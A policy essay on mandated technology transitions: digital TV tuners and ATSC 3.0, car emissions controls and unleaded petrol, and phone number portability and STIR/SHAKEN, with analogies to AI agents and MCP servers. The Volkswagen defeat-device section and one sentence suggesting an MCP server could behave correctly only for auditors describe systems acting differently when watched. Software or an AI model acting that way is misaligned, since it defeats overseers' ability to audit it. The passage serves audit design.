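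The parties disagreed about what a digital tuner would cost once production had grown. Zenith, which held patents on the digital transmission system, expected the tuner to cost about as much as an analogue one by 2007. Motorola forecast an extra $50 on the price of a set by 2006, and Thomson $75 by 2007 or 2008. The CEA said $200 "for the foreseeable future". A study by the consultancy Arthur D. Little, which the broadcasters submitted, put the figure at about $16 by 2006. It also predicted that 65% of households would have digital reception by then with a phased mandate, but only 8.5% without one. Economists working for the CEA objected that the study ignored the sales that higher prices would prevent and assumed manufacturers would realise savings at once. The FCC accepted that the study might have weaknesses, but considered even the manufacturers' projected costs acceptable.

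The CEA's forecast was too high. By 2008 a complete converter box, with its own case, power supply and remote control, sold for about $40 to $80, so the tuner inside must have cost less.

### Cable viewers and the cost of tuners they did not use

Commissioner Kevin Martin voted against the order. He argued that only about 15% of consumers relied on antennas, while everyone who bought a set would pay for the tuner. The FCC counted sets instead of households and found that about 81 million, or 30% of the total, used an antenna. Of those, 34.5 million, such as second sets in bedrooms, were in homes that also paid for cable or satellite.

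Martin's objection has some force even with the FCC's figure. The alternative was for owners of sets that needed digital reception to buy converter boxes. If 30% of sets need digital reception, putting a tuner in every set is cheaper only when a tuner costs less than 30% of the price of a box. At the 2002 box price of $500, the tuner would have to cost less than $150. Arthur D. Little expected boxes to cost $218 by 2006 without a mandate, which lowers the limit to about $65. Motorola's tuner forecast of $50 is below that limit, but Thomson's $75 is above it. If a box costs $60, the limit is $18.

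The calculation leaves out several benefits. Mass production of tuners for sets probably helped make the boxes cheap, since both need similar chips. A household might also cancel its cable subscription years after buying the set and then need the tuner. And most cable and satellite systems in 2002 carried few or no digital broadcasts, so many subscribers could see them only with a tuner.

The mandate also raised the question of who would pay. The FCC cited a broadcasters' study finding that antenna-only homes tended to have lower incomes, so putting a tuner in every set spread some of their costs over richer cable subscribers. But people with low incomes also buy cheap sets, whose prices would rise by the largest proportion. TV Tech's *FCC Mandates DTV Tuners* reports that the Consumer Federation of America called the decision "an outrage", while another group, Consumer Action, wanted the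 government to require broadcasters to provide digital programmes instead. That would have resembled the requirement on distributors in Caoui's cinema study.

Martin proposed that the same sets also receive digital cable, which he understood manufacturers could build in for about the same cost. The 70% of households with cable would then have gotten some benefit for what they paid. The FCC agreed that cable compatibility mattered but decided not to wait for it. On the evidence available in 2002, the order was defensible if one trusted the lower forecasts, but Martin's combined version would have been easier to defend.

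### The switch-off and the coupons

In February 2006 a new law dropped the 85% test and set a firm date of 17 February 2009 for the end of analogue. Slow adoption could then delay it only if Congress changed the law again. The FCC also made shops label analogue-only sets from 2007.

Congress subsidized converter boxes that translated digital signals into the old format, so households could keep their existing sets. A household could request two $40 coupons towards the boxes from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, and the law allowed up to $1.5 billion for the program. An adapter that translated between an old agent protocol and a new one would do the same job. Software is much cheaper to copy than a box, but someone would have to keep the adapter working and secure.

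The NTIA had to reserve money for every coupon until it expired after 90 days, even though many people never used theirs. The programme therefore reached its spending limit in early January 2009, and the NTIA began putting applicants on a waiting list. At the start of February, Nielsen, which measures television audiences, estimated that about 5.8 million households, or 5%, were completely unready for the switch.

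Congress responded by moving the date to 12 June and adding $650 million for the programme. Stations could still switch early, and more than a third of full-power stations had turned off their analogue signals by the original date. By mid-June Nielsen's estimate of unprepared households had fallen to about 2.5 million, or 2%. The extra four months helped, though some of the households that got ready in that time would have bought a box within days of losing their picture in February. Three years' notice had not made everyone act, and many people also needed the coupon.

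The NTIA issued about 64 million coupons, and people redeemed a little over half, at a cost to the government of roughly $1.4 billion. People who bought new sets paid for the tuners themselves. At $50 a set and 25 million sets a year, that would come to $1.25 billion annually, so buyers may well have paid more in total than the government did. Against these costs, mobile companies and other bidders had offered about $19 billion in 2008 for part of the spectrum that stations were giving up.

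### The same question again

Broadcasters now want to replace the digital standard too. Its successor, ATSC 3.0 or NextGen TV, combines broadcasting with internet technology and offers sharper pictures and better emergency alerts. Most existing sets cannot receive it. In 2017 the FCC let stations adopt it as long as they kept broadcasting their main programmes in the current format, ATSC 1.0.

This time the government has not lent stations a second channel. As the FCC's *Fifth Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2025) explains, a station cannot broadcast both ATSC 1.0 and ATSC 3.0 on one channel, so stations in the same city share channels. One station carries several stations' 3.0 signals, and others carry its programmes in 1.0. Each station gets only a small part of a channel for 3.0, too little to show much of what the new format can do. By the end of 2024, manufacturers had sold about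 14 million 3.0 sets in a country with 125 million television households.

The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB) describes a "cycle of hesitation" much like that of 1962. In February 2025 it asked the FCC to end 1.0 broadcasts by full-power stations in the 55 largest markets in February 2028 and elsewhere in February 2030, and to require 3.0 tuners in all new sets. In its notice that October, the FCC instead proposed to let each station decide when to stop its 1.0 broadcasts. It asked for comments on a tuner requirement but did not propose one.

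The set makers' association, now called the Consumer Technology Association (CTA), again opposes a tuner mandate. It found that 55-inch sets with 3.0 tuners cost about $80 more than similar sets without them, and it expects more than half of the sets sold each year by 2028 to include the tuners even without a mandate. That forecast weakens the case for a mandate, but it does not cover the sets people already own. The CTA also warned that immediately ending the obligation to broadcast in 1.0 would be a "de facto" tuner mandate, since viewers would need new equipment even if the rule did not require tuners.

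Public Knowledge (2026), a consumer group, objected that stations would cut off ATSC 1.0 on their own timelines, so viewers' situations would differ from market to market. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026) supported ending the obligation because broadcasters could then manage the change without anyone being forced to join it. Edward Czarnecki, a board member of the committee behind ATSC 3.0, used game theory to compare transitions with and without a target date. Winslow (2026) reports that Czarnecki concluded an indefinite transition was the policy "least able to address the coordination problem". His conclusion assumes that broadcasting still serves the public and that 3.0 would preserve or improve it, which is part of what the two sides dispute.

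Encryption raises a problem that the 2002 order did not have to solve. The 3.0 format lets stations encrypt their signals and sign them so that a set can verify which station sent them. A private body founded by the major networks and large broadcasters runs both the encryption and signing systems. After stations began encrypting, many owners of the best-selling 3.0 receiver box could not watch some channels because its maker had not obtained the necessary approval. Thousands of people complained to the FCC. If the FCC required 3.0 tuners, every set maker might need that body's approval to sell a working product. A mandate for signed tools or verified agents could give similar power to whoever issued the credentials.

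The FCC has been more careful this time about writing a technical specification into law. For the 1996 standard, it had to change its rules to recognise each new version, as it did in 2002. Its rule on how stations must transmit 3.0 signals expires in July 2027 unless the FCC extends it again. The expiry date lets the standard develop, but it leaves set makers less certain that a tuner built today will still work.

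Butts (2026), in *NAB*, reported that by July 2026 about 76% of households could receive a 3.0 signal if they had the equipment, and that a group of broadcasters and suppliers was planning converter boxes for under $60. At the time, the industry expected a decision by the end of the year. By November, Butts (2026), in *LPTV Advocates Continue to Push for Voluntary 1.0 Shutdown*, thought the broadcasters' proposed dates were highly unlikely to hold.

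At a conference on 2 December, the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, said the agency was not "all in" on ATSC 3.0. Tayloe and Daneman (2026) report in *Carr* that he was also considering a rival format based on 5G, an auction of broadcasters' spectrum, and doing nothing. An executive at Gray, a large station owner, told the same conference that manufacturers would not commit to 3.0 without a "hard sunset date". In the 2000s Congress had its own strong reason to set such a date, because it wanted the spectrum back. Under the NAB's plan broadcasters would keep their spectrum, so the government has less to gain from forcing viewers to replace or adapt their sets. Carr expects the FCC to consider the future of that spectrum in 2027.

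## Vehicle emissions equipment: binding new cars and waiting for the old ones to go

In 1970 the U.S. Congress ordered deep cuts in the exhaust pollution of new cars and required no changes to the roughly 90 million already on the road. Cleaner cars could share the road with old ones, so drivers did not all have to switch by a set date, as antenna households did when television went digital. But the air would improve only as fast as people scrapped their old cars.

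The catalytic converter, a canister in the exhaust pipe, made most of the cuts possible. It contains metals such as platinum that help turn carbon monoxide and unburned fuel (hydrocarbons) into carbon dioxide and water. Carmakers could add it without changing the engine much, but it needed unleaded petrol, which few stations sold.

### A limit that one test car could meet

The 1970 amendments to the Clean Air Act required cars from the 1975 model year onward to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons than the 1970 limits allowed. Each car had to stay within the new limits for 50,000 miles. Congress did not specify a device, as Equitable Growth (2016) points out, and it knew the technology was not ready. It also had reason to doubt that the industry would hurry, because the Justice Department had sued the four largest carmakers in 1969 for conspiring to delay emission controls.

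Congress allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to postpone the limits by one year if carmakers had tried in good faith and effective technology was still unavailable, a provision one senator called a "realistic escape hatch". Five companies applied in spring 1972, and EPA's administrator, William Ruckelshaus, turned them all down.

Four carmakers went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which found EPA's evidence too weak in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). Carmakers and their suppliers had tested about 500 cars. One had met the limits, and nobody had driven any of them 50,000 miles with the proposed controls. EPA had therefore predicted each car's emissions at 50,000 miles by multiplying its emissions at 4,000 miles by a deterioration factor. It then adjusted the results for lead in the fuel, a replacement catalyst and the difference between prototypes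 and production cars. For General Motors, EPA started with emissions from cars that had no catalytic converter and estimated how much one would reduce them.

The court compared the two mistakes EPA could make. An unnecessary delay would make the air slightly dirtier for one model year. If EPA refused a delay and the carmakers then couldn't meet the limits, it would have to let production fall or relax the limits at the last minute. Relaxing them would hurt whichever company had prepared best. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors, and it could end up competing against cars that performed better and didn't carry the same expensive equipment. The court concluded that wrongly refusing the delay was the greater risk, and sent the decision back to EPA.

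When a government announces a rule and then retreats, the companies that complied early bear most of the loss. The option-value argument for waiting leaves this out because it treats an industry's compliance cost as one sum. A client maker that stopped connecting to unauthenticated MCP servers before a legal deadline would be in Ford's position if the government then postponed the deadline.

### Starting with California

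Ruckelshaus granted the delay in April 1973 but set interim limits for 1975. His *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973) describes rapid improvement in the technology. Six General Motors cars had by then completed 50,000 miles, and three of them still met the original limits. He thought models making up 66% of sales would almost certainly pass.

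Ruckelshaus's main worry was production. The industry would need more than ten million catalysts in the first year and had never mass-produced them. Carmakers had an obvious interest in saying this was risky. But two suppliers of catalysts or their parts gave similar warnings, and he gave their evidence more weight because they would lose sales if there was a delay.

He therefore set limits that he expected to require catalysts on every car sold in California, which bought about a tenth of the country's new cars. Looser limits applied elsewhere.

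| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide |
|---|---|---|
| Car without controls | 8.7 | 87 |
| 1974 federal limit | 3.0 | 28 |
| 1975 interim limit, outside California | 1.5 | 15 |
| 1975 interim limit, California | 0.9 | 9.0 |
| Original 1975 limit | 0.41 | 3.4 |

The carmakers went further than Ruckelshaus required. General Motors soon found that catalysts let it tune engines for better performance without using more fuel, and planned to put them on most of its cars nationwide. Ruckelshaus's staff expected the controls on a catalyst-equipped 1975 car to cost about $160 more than those on a 1973 model, including $57 for the catalyst.

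Congress extended the one-year delay in 1974 and again in 1977. According to *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, published by MECA, the trade body for makers of emission controls, the final deadlines were the 1980 model year for hydrocarbons and 1983 for carbon monoxide, five and eight years after the original deadline.

The interim limits allowed a new car about 17% of the pollution of an uncontrolled one, while the original limits would have allowed 4% or 5%. New cars outside California could therefore pollute about four times as much as Congress had intended, but far less than before. If EPA had suspended the law for a year without setting interim limits, it would have lost that reduction too.

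### Unleaded petrol before the cars that needed it

Refiners had added lead to petrol since the 1920s because it was a cheap way to raise octane, which prevents engine knock. Lead coats the metals in a catalyst, so exhaust gases cannot reach them. In tests, EPA found that a single tank of leaded petrol tripled a car's hydrocarbon emissions on average and doubled its carbon monoxide. A slightly poisoned catalyst partly recovered when the car went back to unleaded, but continued use of leaded petrol did permanent damage.

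Regulators had to bind petrol stations as well as carmakers. In January 1973, EPA (1973) required unleaded petrol to be generally available by 1 July 1974, shortly before the 1975 models went on sale. Any station that sold at least 200,000 gallons a year had to offer at least one unleaded grade. This covered about 45% of stations, which sold two-thirds of the country's petrol, and spared small ones the expense. Unleaded pumps had to have narrower nozzles, and cars with catalysts had filler necks too small for a leaded nozzle.

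Oil companies sued, arguing that EPA should leave the supply of unleaded petrol to the market. In *Amoco Oil Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1974), the D.C. Circuit agreed that enough cars would eventually need unleaded petrol for stations to stock it voluntarily. But new cars made up only about 10% of the fleet, and nobody knew how many of the first ones would have catalysts. If drivers could not find the right petrol, the court warned, "the new car market may well collapse". Requiring stations to stock it avoided the kind of delay that had held back digital television.

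The court changed one part of the rule. EPA had made refiners liable whenever a station under their brand sold contaminated unleaded petrol, because a few refiners could police their supply chains better than EPA could police every station. The judges still presumed refiners were liable but let them avoid liability by proving they were not at fault.

Cars with catalytic converters needed unleaded petrol, which also limited where people could take them. Outside the United States, only Canada and Mexico sold it in 1975. Under a rule EPA announced that July in *Working Catalysts Required on Imported Cars* (1975), a car driven in any other foreign country needed a new converter before its owner could bring it back.

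### Drivers who used leaded petrol anyway

A narrow filler neck kept drivers from adding leaded petrol by mistake, but they could widen it or use a funnel. Leaded petrol was cheaper, and a car still ran normally after the fuel had ruined its catalyst. *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985) reports that about 15.5% of the vehicles that needed unleaded petrol in EPA's 1983 survey had received leaded. A later survey of 4,426 vehicles in 14 cities put the figure at 14% and found obvious tampering with emission controls in 22%, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Smog Control Abuse Cited* (1985).

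*Vehicle misfueling in California* reports a much lower misfueling rate, about 2%, based on watching drivers refuel between 1977 and 1982. The figures may be compatible, because EPA's inspectors looked for traces of lead and damaged filler necks, so they could catch a driver who had used leaded petrol only now and then. Observers at a petrol station would usually miss that driver. EPA's measure is more relevant to catalyst damage, since a few tanks of leaded petrol can do lasting harm.

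Policing individual drivers was impractical. In *EPA's Tampering and Fuel Switching Programs* (1979), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, judged that active enforcement against tampering with emissions equipment would need a large staff and probably be impractical at the federal level. It recommended a public awareness campaign instead. Five years later, EPA had about 750 cases under investigation, an official said in EPA Journal's *Protecting Our Air* (1984), while tampering or the wrong petrol affected more than a third of light vehicles from 1975 onwards.

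In 1985 EPA then ordered refiners to cut the lead in leaded petrol from 1.10 grams a gallon to 0.10 by January 1986. The main purpose was to protect people, especially children, from lead, but the rule would also make leaded petrol more expensive to produce than unleaded. Schwartz and colleagues assumed that this would eliminate 80% of misfuelling. The rule was far more practical than inspecting tailpipes, because EPA had to regulate refineries instead of tens of millions of drivers. The closest equivalent for agent software would be to make the secure way of connecting a server the easiest to set up.

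### How long a fleet takes to turn over

Suppose a rule applies to every new car and people replace 10% of the fleet each year, roughly the court's figure for the early 1970s. If every car is equally likely to be replaced, 90% of the old cars remain after one year, 81% after two and 0.9^*t* after *t* years. Half the fleet complies after 6.6 years, but 90% compliance takes almost 22. If people always scrap the oldest cars first, compliance reaches 50% after five years and 90% after nine.

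| Fleet replaced each year | Which cars go | Years until half comply | Years until 90% comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Any car, at random | 6.6 | 21.9 |
| 10% | Oldest first | 5 | 9 |
| 6% | Any car, at random | 11.2 | 37.2 |
| 6% | Oldest first | 8.3 | 15 |

Real fleets fall between these cases, because old cars are more likely to be scrapped, but some new ones crash and some old ones last for decades. Americans now replace closer to 6% of their cars a year, so a rule for new cars takes longer to work than it did in 1975. Car-to-car radio, which needs equipment in both cars, would deliver its benefits even more slowly. Software does not wear out as cars do, so MCP servers may be replaced at quite different rates.

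Newer cars also travel more miles each year, so pollution falls faster than you would expect from counting vehicles. According to EPA Journal, highway vehicles emitted 27% less carbon monoxide in 1984 than in 1970, although Americans drove about 50% more miles. Emissions per mile had therefore fallen by about half, ten model years after catalysts arrived. The limits for new cars had fallen by much more, but old cars, tampering and poor maintenance kept average emissions up.

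The switch to unleaded petrol took just as long. EPA's ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles took effect on 1 January 1996, more than 21 years after stations had to start selling unleaded (EPA, 1996). By then leaded petrol made up well under 1% of sales, so the ban affected few drivers. EPA had kept leaded petrol available for as long as many cars depended on it, which meant more lead in the air and more misfuelling.

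### Why a stricter rule can keep old cars on the road

The table assumes that the rule does not affect how quickly people replace their cars. In 1982 the economist Howard Gruenspecht argued that it does. Pollution controls raise the price of new cars, so some buyers choose used ones instead. Used cars become more valuable, so owners repair some old cars they would otherwise have scrapped. In his simulations, tightening the limits on new cars could increase total pollution for some years, because the extra old cars polluted much more than new ones.

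In *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy*, Jacobsen and van Benthem (2015) later estimated this Gruenspecht effect for a related policy, fuel economy standards. Using changes in petrol prices, they found that a 1% increase in a used car's value reduces scrapping by about 0.7%. In their model, 13% to 16% of the fuel savings expected from the standards disappear because people keep used vehicles longer.

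Their estimate implies, roughly, that if a rule raises used-car values by 10%, scrapping falls by 7%, from 10% of the fleet a year to 9.3%. The time to 90% compliance then grows from about 22 years to almost 24. The first catalysts probably had a smaller effect. Their $160 cost was about 3% of the price of a typical new car in 1975, and a 3% rise in used-car values would add only about half a year. This delay is a good reason to keep the cost of a new-car rule down, but a weak reason to have no rule.

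Grandfathering could have a similar effect on software. If a security rule applied only to new servers and was expensive to meet, developers would have a reason to keep exempt old servers running.

### Retrofitting used cars and diesel trucks

Requiring retrofits avoids the wait for old cars to be replaced, but makes existing owners pay. California tried this on ordinary cars in the 1960s and again in the early 1970s. The later programme covered the 1966 to 1970 model years and required a device that changed the ignition timing to reduce nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. The law capped the cost at about $35, including installation. Drivers complained that the device made their engines overheat and burn more fuel, and the legislature soon limited the programme largely to cars that were changing owners.

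California later had more success with a much more expensive retrofit. Diesel trucks can run for decades, so waiting for owners to replace them would have been especially slow. In 2008 the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's clean-air regulator, adopted a rule requiring owners of existing heavy trucks to fit soot filters or buy newer vehicles. A filter typically cost $10,000 to $20,000. By January 2023 the rule required nearly all diesel trucks and buses in the state to have an engine from 2010 or later, so owners ultimately had to replace older engines.

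CARB had applied an earlier rule to trucks serving ports. Chelsea Preble and colleagues measured exhaust from passing trucks near the Port of Oakland and found that the share with filters rose from 2% in 2009 to 99% in 2013. Average emissions of black carbon, the main component of diesel soot, fell by 76%, and nitrogen oxides fell by 53%. If owners had replaced 10% of the trucks each year and retrofitted none, only 34% would have been new after four years.

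The port had two advantages over a city full of private cars: it could turn noncompliant trucks away at the gate, and public grants paid part of the cost for many owners. Even so, some drivers bought a filter to meet the 2010 deadline and then had to replace the whole truck by 2014, because the second stage of the rule required a newer engine. A government that plans to tighten a rule again soon should probably let owners go straight to the final requirement.

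The statewide rule was harder to enforce. CARB relaxed it during the recession and gave small fleets more time in 2014. A company that had already paid to comply sued, saying the extensions let its competitors undercut it. The D.C. Circuit had feared this harm to early compliers in 1973. In 2018 a state appeals court ruled that CARB had not properly assessed the effects of the change, including on competition. From 2020 the state refused to register noncompliant trucks, which gave it a way to enforce the rule through registration as well as at the ports.

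The $35 device failed and the $10,000 filter largely succeeded, so cost per vehicle cannot fully explain the results. There were far fewer trucks than cars, each filter removed much more pollution, and the trucks belonged to businesses that could pass on some of the expense. The car programme required millions of voters to pay for something that seemed to make their cars worse.

### A common port for checking compliance

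Emission controls can fail without the driver noticing, so California required a second add-on, a system that checks whether they are working. The version called OBD-II (on-board diagnostics) became standard on new cars across the United States in the 1996 model year.

To test the catalyst, for example, the car's computer compares readings from oxygen sensors before and after it. A healthy catalyst stores and releases oxygen, so the second sensor's reading stays fairly steady. If that reading starts to swing like the first sensor's, the catalyst has stopped working well. The computer then turns on a dashboard light and stores a fault code, which any mechanic or inspector can read through a 16-pin socket near the driver's seat. It also records which self-tests have finished, so an owner can't pass an inspection just by erasing the codes on the way there.

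Before OBD-II, each manufacturer had its own connectors and codes. Regulators standardised the socket and the main codes but at first allowed several methods of sending the data. They didn't require a single method until the 2008 model year, after manufacturers had gained experience with a newer design. In the meantime, inspectors needed equipment that could handle all the permitted methods. For newer cars, many states eventually replaced the tailpipe test with a check through the socket that takes minutes. A comparable rule for MCP servers might require a standard way for an auditor to query their security settings and logs.

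The port also gave other people access to the car's systems. In 2015 researchers at the University of California, San Diego, showed that they could control a Corvette's brakes by sending text messages to an insurance device plugged into its port. Some owners used the port to install software that switched off their pollution controls. EPA's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) estimated that people had removed the controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickups over about a decade. A standard interface for checking a product needs to authenticate whoever connects to it and limit what they can change.

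### The Volkswagen defeat device

OBD-II relies on manufacturers to program it honestly. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with a defeat device, code that recognised an emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and how long the engine had run. The cars controlled nitrogen oxides properly during the test but reduced the controls on the road, where they emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. The diagnostic system did not expose this, because Volkswagen had programmed both the controls and the checks on them.

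Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the discrepancy by putting portable measuring equipment in cars and driving them on ordinary roads. CARB and EPA investigated, and Volkswagen offered a software recall that made little difference. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after the regulators said they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. An MCP server could likewise give an auditor the right answers and treat ordinary users differently, so some of the auditor's calls would need to be indistinguishable from normal use.

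Regulators could make Volkswagen responsible for the cars, though they could not repair them through the port. In a 2016 settlement, the company agreed to buy back or modify at least 85% of the roughly 480,000 affected cars with 2-litre engines, and set aside up to $10 billion for buybacks and compensation. Because owners received money instead of a bill, this retrofit was much easier to carry out than California's.

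## Telephone networks: number portability and caller authentication

By the time the American government ordered two additions to the shared telephone network, carriers were thoroughly locked in to it because leaving would have cut their customers off from everyone else. Carriers could change the equipment inside their own networks and leave almost every phone alone, whereas cleaner air had to wait for old cars to wear out. The first addition, number portability, lets customers keep their number when they change company. The second, caller authentication, attaches a digital signature to a call so that the receiving carrier can check the number it displays. Caller authentication is the closest precedent for giving AI agents an identity that others can verify.

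### Routing a call to a number that has moved

The first six digits of an American phone number used to identify the switch that served it, so a customer who moved to a competitor needed a new number. This gave a plumber with his number painted on his van a good reason to stay with his phone company.

Number portability separates a phone number from the network address used to route calls. A customer who switches carriers can therefore keep her number.

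1. Carrier B records the move in a shared database, along with a *location routing number*, a ten-digit number that identifies B's switch.
2. When someone calls her, a carrier on the route, normally the last one before the call reaches her network, looks up the number the caller dialled.
3. That carrier sends the call towards the location routing number. It puts the dialled number in a separate field and adds a marker so that no other carrier repeats the lookup.
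4. B's switch recognises its own routing number, reads the dialled number from the separate field and rings her phone.

A carrier without lookup equipment could pay another carrier to do the lookups. Upgraded and older networks could therefore still exchange calls, which makes the lookup system an add-on rather than a replacement.

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required local phone companies to offer number portability as far as technically feasible. The FCC first set performance requirements without choosing a method, then endorsed location routing numbers in 1997 after the industry had largely settled on them. Local carriers introduced portability in the 100 largest metropolitan areas between late 1997 and the end of 1998.

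Mobile companies took much longer. The Act's duty did not cover them, so the FCC used its general powers and gave them until June 1999. Their networks also used the phone number to identify the handset, so they had to split it into two numbers, one for callers to dial and one for the network. Even carriers in areas without portability had to support the separate numbers, or visiting customers would have lost service.

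The mobile industry argued that its market was already competitive and that the money for portability would be better spent on coverage. The FCC moved the deadline to March 2000, then November 2002 and finally 24 November 2003, and a federal appeals court rejected the industry's last challenge in June 2003. Mobile subscriptions roughly doubled during the delay, to nearly 160 million. Portability was still possible with the larger installed base because the work remained inside the carriers' networks.

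### What portability did to prices

In theory, number portability could raise prices. Suppose there is no portability, a carrier must charge everyone the same price, and each customer uses one minute, which costs the carrier 5 cents. The carrier has 100 customers who would pay 10 cents rather than give up their numbers, and a price of 7 cents would attract 20 new ones. It earns $5.00 by charging 10 cents and $2.40 by charging 7, so it exploits its existing customers by charging 10. If the lower price would attract 200 new customers, the carrier would earn $6.00 by charging 7 cents, so it cuts its price. It may cut further if it expects to lock in the new customers. In a fast-growing market, portability could weaken that competition by making each new customer less valuable to win.

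Viard tested this in *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?* using toll-free 800 numbers, which became portable in May 1993. The market was growing quickly, and Viard notes that regulation barred carriers from charging old and new customers different prices. To separate the effect of portability from a general fall in phone prices, Viard compared AT&T's private business network contracts with and without toll-free service in a 2001 draft. The finished study found that both AT&T and its rival MCI cut toll-free prices in response to portability. Prices fell more on larger contracts, whose holders had probably spent the most on advertising their numbers.

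Mobile portability had a similar effect. *Reducing Switching Costs to Promote Competition* (Chen, Syed Shah and Zhu, 2025) used data on American phone plans and carriers and found that average prices fell significantly after portability began in November 2003, with larger firms cutting more. Minjung Park had earlier estimated that prices fell by about 1% on plans with the fewest minutes, 5% on medium plans and 7% on the largest. Sean Lyons compared countries and found that portability lowered prices and increased switching only where moving a number took no more than about five days.

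Based on these figures, the postponement cost customers roughly $8 billion, assuming portability would have cut the average mobile bill of about $45 a month by 3%, or $1.35, for an average of about 120 million subscriptions over 53 months. Most of this would have been a transfer from carriers to customers, not a loss to the economy as a whole, and portability might have had a smaller effect on bills in 1999. Even when a mandate remains feasible for years, delaying it can be expensive for the people it would have helped.

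A similar rule for agents might let a business keep an agent's identifier and permissions when it changes provider.

### How a carrier signs a call

For a long time, callers could supply their own caller ID, and the receiving carrier could not tell whether it was genuine. Fraudsters used this to display a bank's number or one that looked local, a practice called spoofing.

The remedy is called STIR/SHAKEN. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, developed STIR, the underlying set of protocols. STIR allowed many ways of doing the same thing, so two telecoms industry bodies wrote SHAKEN to make carriers' versions compatible.

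1. A customer places a call. Her carrier, the originating carrier, considers what it knows about her and about her right to use the number.
2. The carrier creates a small file called a PASSporT, which includes the calling number and a grade of A, B or C for how much the carrier can vouch for.
3. It signs the file with a private cryptographic key and puts it in the message that sets up the call, along with the address of a certificate containing the matching public key.
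4. The receiving carrier fetches the certificate, checks that an approved authority issued it and uses the public key to verify the signature. If anyone has altered the number on the way, the check fails.
5. The receiving carrier can feed the result into the software that decides whether to block the call or label it as likely spam.

The grades, called attestation levels, make different claims.

| Level | The signing carrier put the call on the internet-based network | It can identify its customer | It has verified the customer's right to the number |
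|---|---|---|---|
| A (full) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B (partial) | Yes | Yes | No |
| C (gateway) | Not necessarily | No | No |

A carrier that brings in a call from abroad would usually give it a C, because it has no relationship with the caller. None of the levels describes what the caller intends to say, so a fraudster who rents a number under his own name can properly receive an A.

Carriers also need permission to sign calls. An industry body called the Governance Authority sets the rules, an administrator issues tokens to eligible carriers, and the carriers exchange the tokens for certificates from any of 11 approved certification authorities. The certificates expire, so a carrier has to show its token again to keep signing. In principle, the Governance Authority can shut out a dishonest carrier by revoking its token.

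### Deadlines, and the carriers that got more time

Carriers had the kind of waiting problem that Farrell and Saloner described. Signing calls does little good until receiving carriers check the signatures, and those carriers have little to check until others sign. Congress addressed this in December 2019 by passing the TRACED Act, which directed the FCC to require STIR/SHAKEN. The FCC's order, published in the Federal Register (2020), gave carriers until 30 June 2021 to install it in the parts of their networks that use the Internet Protocol (IP).

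Small carriers with 100,000 lines or fewer got two more years to comply. The FCC reasoned that the cost was high relative to their revenue, that few vendors served them and that prices would probably fall. The delay also seemed to carry little risk because these carriers had few of the country's subscribers, but subscriber counts were a poor measure of that risk, since a robocaller needs only one willing carrier of any size. The FCC later found that small carriers without their own network equipment were especially likely to be a source of illegal robocalls, and brought their deadline forward to June 2022.

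The FCC needed several more orders to cover the companies in the middle of a call's route. A 2022 order extended the duty to companies that bring in foreign calls, and a 2023 order extended it to the first domestic company to receive an unsigned call. Each group had to follow at least the version of the standards in force at its own deadline, so carriers can lawfully use different versions. In May 2026 the FCC asked whether it should require everyone to use the latest version.

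### Where signatures disappear

STIR/SHAKEN does not work on older telephone equipment, whose messages have no place for the signature. A call can start and finish on modern IP networks and still lose its signature on an older link between them. If a call passes through three connections, each with an 80% chance of using IP, the signature survives about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

The TRACED Act gave these older networks an extension until a suitable method was reasonably available. In the meantime, carriers could upgrade or show that they were taking part in industry work on a solution. This light duty gave them little reason to finish the work quickly.

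The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2025) proposed giving carriers two years to move to IP or adopt another authentication method, according to Cloud Communications' *Non-IP Networks and STIR/SHAKEN*. In one such method, the originating carrier uploads a signed file to a server and the receiving carrier downloads it, while the call itself travels over the old equipment.

The FCC would prefer the old networks to disappear. In October 2025 it proposed ending rules that make the established local phone companies connect with competitors in older ways, with a target date of 31 December 2028, according to PolicyRisk's *FCC Trims Old Rules for Smoother Internet Calls*. In March 2026 the FCC (2026) made it easier for companies to retire copper lines. Caller authentication was added to the existing phone network and cannot work on all of it, which has become one more argument for replacing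 the old networks.

In May 2026, with the authentication proposal still pending, the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) proposed several stricter rules. Carriers would not be allowed to deliberately send a call over an older link when they could use a modern one. They would have to block unsigned calls that reach them directly over IP, except emergency calls and, in some cases, calls from abroad. Companies that relay calls between carriers would have to sign calls that arrive from older networks. The FCC acknowledged that dishonest carriers might stop using IP connections altogether to escape the blocking rule.

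### How many calls arrive signed

The best regular figures come from TransNexus, a company that sells STIR/SHAKEN software. It counts the calls that its customers receive from other carriers.

| Month | Calls that arrived signed (TransNexus data) |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 49% |
| September 2025 | 38% |
| February 2026 | 44.5% |
| March 2026 | 42.7% |
| August 2026 | 54.8% |

The August figure, from TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), was the highest the company had seen, and it came more than five years after the main deadline. TransNexus did not explain the rise. It had attributed the earlier fall to calls passing over older equipment, because the number of carriers authorised to sign was growing then. Some of the movement may come from changes in the sample. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from March 2026* (2026) reports a 13.5% drop in one month in the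 number of carriers it saw signing calls.

TNS (2026), which sells call-analysis services, reported that 85% of traffic between the top carriers was signed and verified in 2025, compared with 17.5% between smaller ones. TNS and TransNexus both sell products that address this gap, so they have an interest in drawing attention to it. But their figures, though very different, are consistent if TransNexus's customers exchange many calls with smaller carriers.

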